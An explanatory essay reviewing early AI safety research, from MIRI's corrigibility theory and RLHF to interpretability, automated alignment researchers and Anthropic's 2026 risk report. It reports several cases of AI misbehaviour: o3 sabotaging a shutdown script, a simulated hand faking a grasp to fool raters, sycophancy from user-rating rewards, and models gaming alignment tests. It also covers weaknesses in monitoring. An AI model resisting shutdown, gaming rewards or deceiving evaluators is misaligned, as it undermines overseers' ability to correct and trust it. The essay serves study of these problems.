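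At that time, nobody could have written down a safe superintelligent agent, even with unlimited computing power, because the theory had gaps. For example, AIXI, the standard model of a perfect reasoner, is modelled as standing outside the world, so it can't work out that people might damage or switch off the machine it runs on. MIRI wanted to close such gaps before anyone built a superintelligent agent. It hoped that people who understood the theory would design better systems, but didn't intend its mathematics as a blueprint.

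One gap concerned uncertainty about mathematics. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows everything that follows from its beliefs, but a real machine has to guess the results of calculations it hasn't finished. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant and colleagues solved this with an imaginary market where computer programs bet on mathematical statements. The price of a bet is the reasoner's probability for the statement. The prices count as good if no reasonably fast trader can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. For example, prices for bets that a very distant digit of pi is a 7 should settle near 10%, since a trader could otherwise profit from the error. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can set such prices, though it's far too slow for practical use.

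MIRI also asked how an agent could trust an improved version of itself. Suppose the agent and its successor both act only when they can prove an action safe. To approve the successor, the agent has to show that whatever the successor proves is true. But Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, implies that a consistent proof system can't show in general that whatever it proves is true. The agent can still approve a successor that uses a weaker proof system, but then each generation can prove less than the one before. MIRI found partial solutions but no complete one.

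In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares and colleagues took up a third problem, how to design an agent that would neither resist its off switch nor try to get people to press it. One proposal gives the agent a bonus when someone presses the switch, set so that the agent expects to do equally well whether or not the switch is pressed. But such an agent has no reason to keep the switch working, and might build other machines that lack one. None of the proposals met all the requirements, and they called the problem "wide-open".

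All this work assumed an agent with an explicit goal and a reasoning process that its designers could write down. Developers can't calculate the right bonus for a language model whose goals, if it has any, are spread over billions of numbers. Even so, the questions behind the work came up with language models. In 2025, Palisade Research reported that OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged a shutdown script in 7 of 100 test runs, despite an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown. Claude now leads part of the work on its own successors, so it matters a lot whether one model can reliably judge whether the next is safe. MIRI anticipated both questions years ahead, but developers try to answer them with training and tests, in which its theorems have played little part.

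MIRI's best-known verdict on its own research, that it "largely failed", was about a more engineering-heavy programme that MIRI moved most of its effort to in 2017 and kept largely private. People easily mistake it for a verdict on Agent Foundations. Soares wrote in December 2020 that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in the newer programme to continue it as their main work. Agent Foundations continued on a small scale, with no attempt to expand the team.

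In the 2024 update, however, MIRI judges that there has been little progress across the field, "including at MIRI", relative to what the problem requires. It also writes that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some of its staff more than they had expected. After trying to solve the problem early, MIRI now mostly wanted more time. In 2023 it made policy and public communication its priorities, and by December 2024 MIRI (2024) considered an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments suspended frontier research.

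The standard behind these verdicts is very demanding, since MIRI asks whether research has done enough to prevent extinction. A reader of the update pointed out that perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to the problem, many with similar assumptions. Their failure is weak evidence that nobody can solve it. If early research mainly matters because it attracts people to the field, as Ord suggested in 2014, Agent Foundations looks better. Paul Christiano co-wrote one of MIRI's early papers on logic in 2013, four years before he led the work that did carry over to later systems, although he might well have entered the field without MIRI.

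### Learning from comparisons

That work also began before language models were very useful. The paper came out the same week in June 2017 as Google's paper on the transformer, and its experiments used simulated robots and Atari games. Most of its authors, including Dario Amodei and Shane Legg, worked at OpenAI or DeepMind. The two labs were therefore cooperating on safety while OpenAI's founders worried that DeepMind could create a dictatorship.

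Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, started from the difficulty of writing down what we want. Nobody has a formula for a well-scrambled egg. A simple substitute would probably get a robot to maximise the formula without making anything a person would eat. People know a good egg when they see one, but a learning robot needs a score for hundreds or thousands of hours of behaviour, which is far too much for anyone to watch. The solution was to train a second neural network to predict what people would say:

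1. The agent acts in its environment, at first more or less at random.
2. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and chooses the better one or calls it a tie.
3. The second network, called the reward model, learns to score behaviour in a way that predicts these choices.
4. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the agent to earn higher predicted scores.
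5. The agent's new behaviour supplies new clips, and the process continues.

The reward model adds up its scores over each clip. If the totals for two clips are R₁ and R₂, it predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability

exp(R₁) / [exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)]

If the totals are 3 and 2, for example, the predicted chance that the person will choose the higher-scoring clip is 73%. If the person then chooses the lower-scoring clip, training moves the totals closer together or reverses their order. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which limits how much one careless click can distort the scores.

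Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison and between half an hour and five hours per task, giving feedback on less than 1% of what the agent did. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of their feedback, without anyone writing a formula for one.

The comparisons had to continue during training, because an agent that gets better at earning reward also gets better at finding the reward model's mistakes. Christiano and colleagues tested this by replacing people with a program that judged clips by the game's real score and gave all its feedback at the start. Agents playing Pong then sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to extremely long rallies. However, continued feedback doesn't help if the people giving it misjudge what they see. In its announcement of the paper, OpenAI described a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp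 an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only looked as if it was grasping.

Learning from human preferences carried over to chatbots because it assumes very little about the system being trained. The system must be able to learn from reward, and people must be able to tell which of two results is better, whether those results are backflips or a chatbot's answers. MIRI's theorems required an agent with a particular internal structure, which the systems that arrived didn't have.

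Even so, adapting the method took time. Christiano first wrote about the idea in 2015. A 2017 prototype using an older kind of language model looked unpromising, and OpenAI finished its first full project with language models only in 2019, later than Christiano had planned. This is an example of Ord's serial depth, though the work took a few years rather than decades.

One success, picked out in hindsight, doesn't show that early practical research usually carries over. Safety researchers in 2017 were also building small grid-like test worlds and looking for ways to penalise side effects, and this work has had far less influence on current models.

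### The safety method that made a product

OpenAI's GPT-3 continued text and often ignored instructions. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it might list other things to explain to a six-year-old. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues trained it to imitate good answers written by people. They then trained it on people's rankings of its own answers, using a reward model as in 2017.

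When a model with 1.3 billion adjustable numbers was trained this way, raters preferred its answers to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. For the full-sized model, the extra training took less than 2% of the computing power OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. The method succeeded as alignment work, since the models did more of what users wanted. It also had a large capability spillover, because for many purposes it helped more than making the model a hundred times bigger. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in a similar way, so the launch that led Google to declare a code red depended partly on a safety method. By one estimate, ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users within two months.

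Christiano defended his work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argues that researchers can't do much about harder alignment problems until somebody has implemented the basic solution, because it's hard to interest people in the possible failures of a method nobody has built, and they learn more from a working system than an imaginary one. He adds that more ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other, use the same components. He had never expected the basic method to be enough, because people can't always tell whether an action will have good consequences, and a model might behave well only until it could gain by misbehaving.

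The first of these worries now has a well-known example. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to one of its models because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI thought one cause was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Christiano also thinks the spillover was small. His "wild guess" is that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period, which brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He thinks developers could have done nearly as well by having models imitate good answers, and that someone would soon have developed the method he worked on for profit. He adds that slowing AI by keeping it unhelpful would have led people to underestimate it and caused a more abrupt catch-up later.

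Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, disagreed strongly. He thought the training was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities. He also did not think others were about to do the same, because the only other laboratory that had set up such training was Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI.

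DeepMind trained Sparrow on human feedback and described it two months before ChatGPT came out, which makes it a counterexample. But it gives Christiano's argument little support, because Geoffrey Irving, who had started OpenAI's work on training language models this way, had moved to DeepMind and worked on Sparrow. So it's still unclear how soon people without a safety motive would have developed this method.

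Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mostly because it was a free and convenient chatbot, and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models already were. Later in the discussion, he was willing to treat $10 billion as a 2 to 5% increase in AI investment, which he thought might bring AGI forward by one or two weeks. Habryka guessed that this money was three to five times as harmful as ordinary AI investment because more of it was aimed at AGI. Applying his multiplier to Christiano's estimate gives 3 to 10 weeks. By either estimate, the method brought AGI forward by much less than their argument might suggest.

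But Google also responded to ChatGPT by planning to loosen its safety reviews, which could do harm even if AGI arrives no sooner. This counts mainly against the decision to launch ChatGPT, which Christiano agreed one could reasonably call "really destructive". Researchers could have published the method and studied its failures without releasing a product to the general public, although the method made such a product very tempting.

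If others would soon have invented the method, the research did little harm, but the world would also have had most of its benefits anyway. Christiano answered that doing something sooner still matters. That is true, but the same applies to the harm. His defence is strongest if safety researchers used the head start to study how the method fails. They did some of this, which is probably enough to justify the research.

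### Safety scores that rise with capability

When a method makes models both safer and more useful, it's hard to tell how much safety has improved. *Safetywashing* (2024) examined this problem in dozens of models. It combined their scores on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into one measure of capability, then calculated how strongly scores on each safety benchmark correlated with it. Scores on many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability and also rose with the computing power used in training.

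Some safety benchmarks reward knowledge. For example, a model that knows more facts will find it easier to avoid repeating common misconceptions. A company could therefore train a larger model, do no safety research, and report a better safety score. "Safetywashing" uses its title as the term for presenting capability gains as safety progress. It proposes that safety research should aim at goals that researchers can distinguish from general capability by measurement.

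Its models are now more than two years old, so the correlations describe past systems, but that proposal is still a good standard. Newer models add another difficulty, because they may learn what the tests measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it's hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game them. METR (2026) had similar concerns in March 2026 about Anthropic's alignment tests, because models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested. A better safety score, which in 2024 might have meant only that a model knew more, may now mean that it knows which answers the testers want.

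### Looking inside the network

One way around this is to check what happens inside a model, which is the aim of interpretability. A neural network contains many simple units called neurons, each of which takes in numbers from other neurons and produces a number called its activation. If every neuron responded to one recognisable thing, such as French text or a closing bracket, people could read a model's workings fairly directly.

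Early research on networks that recognise images found many neurons that each responded to one kind of thing, but also some that responded to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) offered an explanation. It showed that a small network can store more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons, as long as few concepts occur at the same time. Much of the field concluded that single neurons were the wrong thing to study. Researchers instead trained extra networks, called sparse autoencoders, to separate the activations into concepts, and in 2024 Anthropic extracted about 34 million concepts from one of its models. The results were mixed. In 2025 a Google DeepMind team found that a much simpler method was better than sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful requests, and gave work on them less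 priority.

Two publications from late 2026 suggest that neurons are easier to understand than most researchers thought. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who had earlier helped study the image networks, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons don't mix unrelated concepts. He estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job. He treats positive and negative activations separately, so a neuron that does one job when its activation is positive and another when it's negative doesn't count as mixed. In November, Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* reported that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

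If this holds for other models, the field probably spent several years and a lot of computing power working around a problem that was smaller than it looked. But Cammarata's figure is an estimate for a single model, and a neuron with one main job may have minor ones that matter. Anthropic's finding also doesn't rule out neurons that do different things on different occasions. Even if researchers knew what each neuron responds to, they would still be far from explaining why a model did something.

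These researchers had real networks on which they could easily test their ideas, but a plausible theory and a few striking examples may still have misled them. This complicates the case for waiting, which assumes that early research will miss its target because the systems don't exist yet. On the other hand, the mistake was fairly easy to reverse. Anthropic had done more than anyone to establish the assumption, and its own researchers went back to neurons when the evidence changed.

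### Whether AI could have done the work later

Early safety research would also have been unnecessary if AI systems can now do the same work faster, as people who want to leave safety research to AI expect. Several experiments in 2026 tested parts of this claim.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave Claude agents ten problems with known tests, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safeguards). Working on one problem at a time, an agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small open model for about half an hour on a single chip, and used the test scores to decide what to try next.

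The best methods reduced all ten failures without much loss of general ability, so they meet the standard that *Safetywashing* proposed. They also worked on a test that the agents hadn't used for training and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The researchers gave 28 experienced people up to eight hours each to develop methods for the same tests, and the agents' best methods beat theirs. Giving the agents the people's ideas as a starting point didn't improve the results.

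The title of Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) claims more than the paper itself, which says only that automating this work "may be practical in the near term". The comparison also favours the agents, since it sets the best of their many attempts against one working day of human effort. Still, the result strongly supports people who wanted to wait. An agent in 2026 would probably do better, for very little money, than someone who spent 2020 looking for a way to make models less deceptive.

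But the agents depended on earlier work by people, who had defined the failures, built the public tests and written the literature that the agents searched. Chen and colleagues chose these problems partly because success was measurable, and they name others where it isn't, such as finding information that a model has but leaves out of its answers. In those cases a person has to judge the results and could miss an automated researcher's errors. So early work on defining and measuring failures seems to have stayed useful longer than early work on fixing them.

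AI is much worse at judging which safety research is worth doing. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of safety proposals and asked which was better in each pair. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Random choices would score at least 60% on 92 pairs about one time in 25, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from guessing. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models. Two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. With so few pairs, the lower scores may not reflect a real decline, but they show no sign of progress.

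The results for capabilities research are very different. As recently as June, METR (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5 poorly chose which measures of success and which information to focus on in an open-ended research task. But in October, Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* tested how well models choose experiments in eight open-ended AI research tasks. The models designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent ran all the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 experts. Models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, models matched the best experts less than four months earlier.

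The two tests aren't directly comparable. In *TasteVal*, a model can run experiments and learn from them, while in *TASTE* it judges a written proposal. *TASTE* also measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong, and who often disagree with one another if people match their labels only 77% of the time. But the same difference in feedback exists in real research. Capabilities researchers can usually find out quickly whether an idea worked by checking whether the model scores higher. Much safety research has no such score, which makes it harder to train an AI to do it and to notice when the AI does it badly.

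AI labour may therefore speed up the two kinds of research unequally. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that Anthropic is developing its systems twice as fast as a year ago. AI agents can help safety research keep up where good tests exist. In other areas, people still have to choose the direction of the research, and those who began years ago have an advantage that AI hasn't yet removed.

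### Why the risk was low in 2026

In August 2026, Anthropic made the case in its *Risk Report* (2026) that misalignment in its own models won't lead to a catastrophe. It argued that the models are unlikely to be very good at doing harm in secret, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably prevent much of the remaining harm. But the company raised its rating for this danger from "very low" to "low", according to a blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

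In a review for METR in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the case. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Based on some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

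METR's review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR says its conclusions didn't change while Anthropic was checking it. This makes the criticism more credible, because Anthropic had the chance to dispute it.

Early safety research was useful, and METR's judgement doesn't contradict that. Training on human preferences gave developers a practical way to make models helpful and mostly well behaved, and the models may be better aligned than anyone can show. But that training rewards behaviour that looks good to people. In 2017 the simulated hand learned to look as if it was doing its task when it wasn't, and nobody has a dependable way to tell when a capable model is doing the same. For now, developers can point out that a misaligned model probably couldn't cause a catastrophe.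 That argument weakens as models become more capable, and in METR's assessment Anthropic doesn't yet have one that could replace it.
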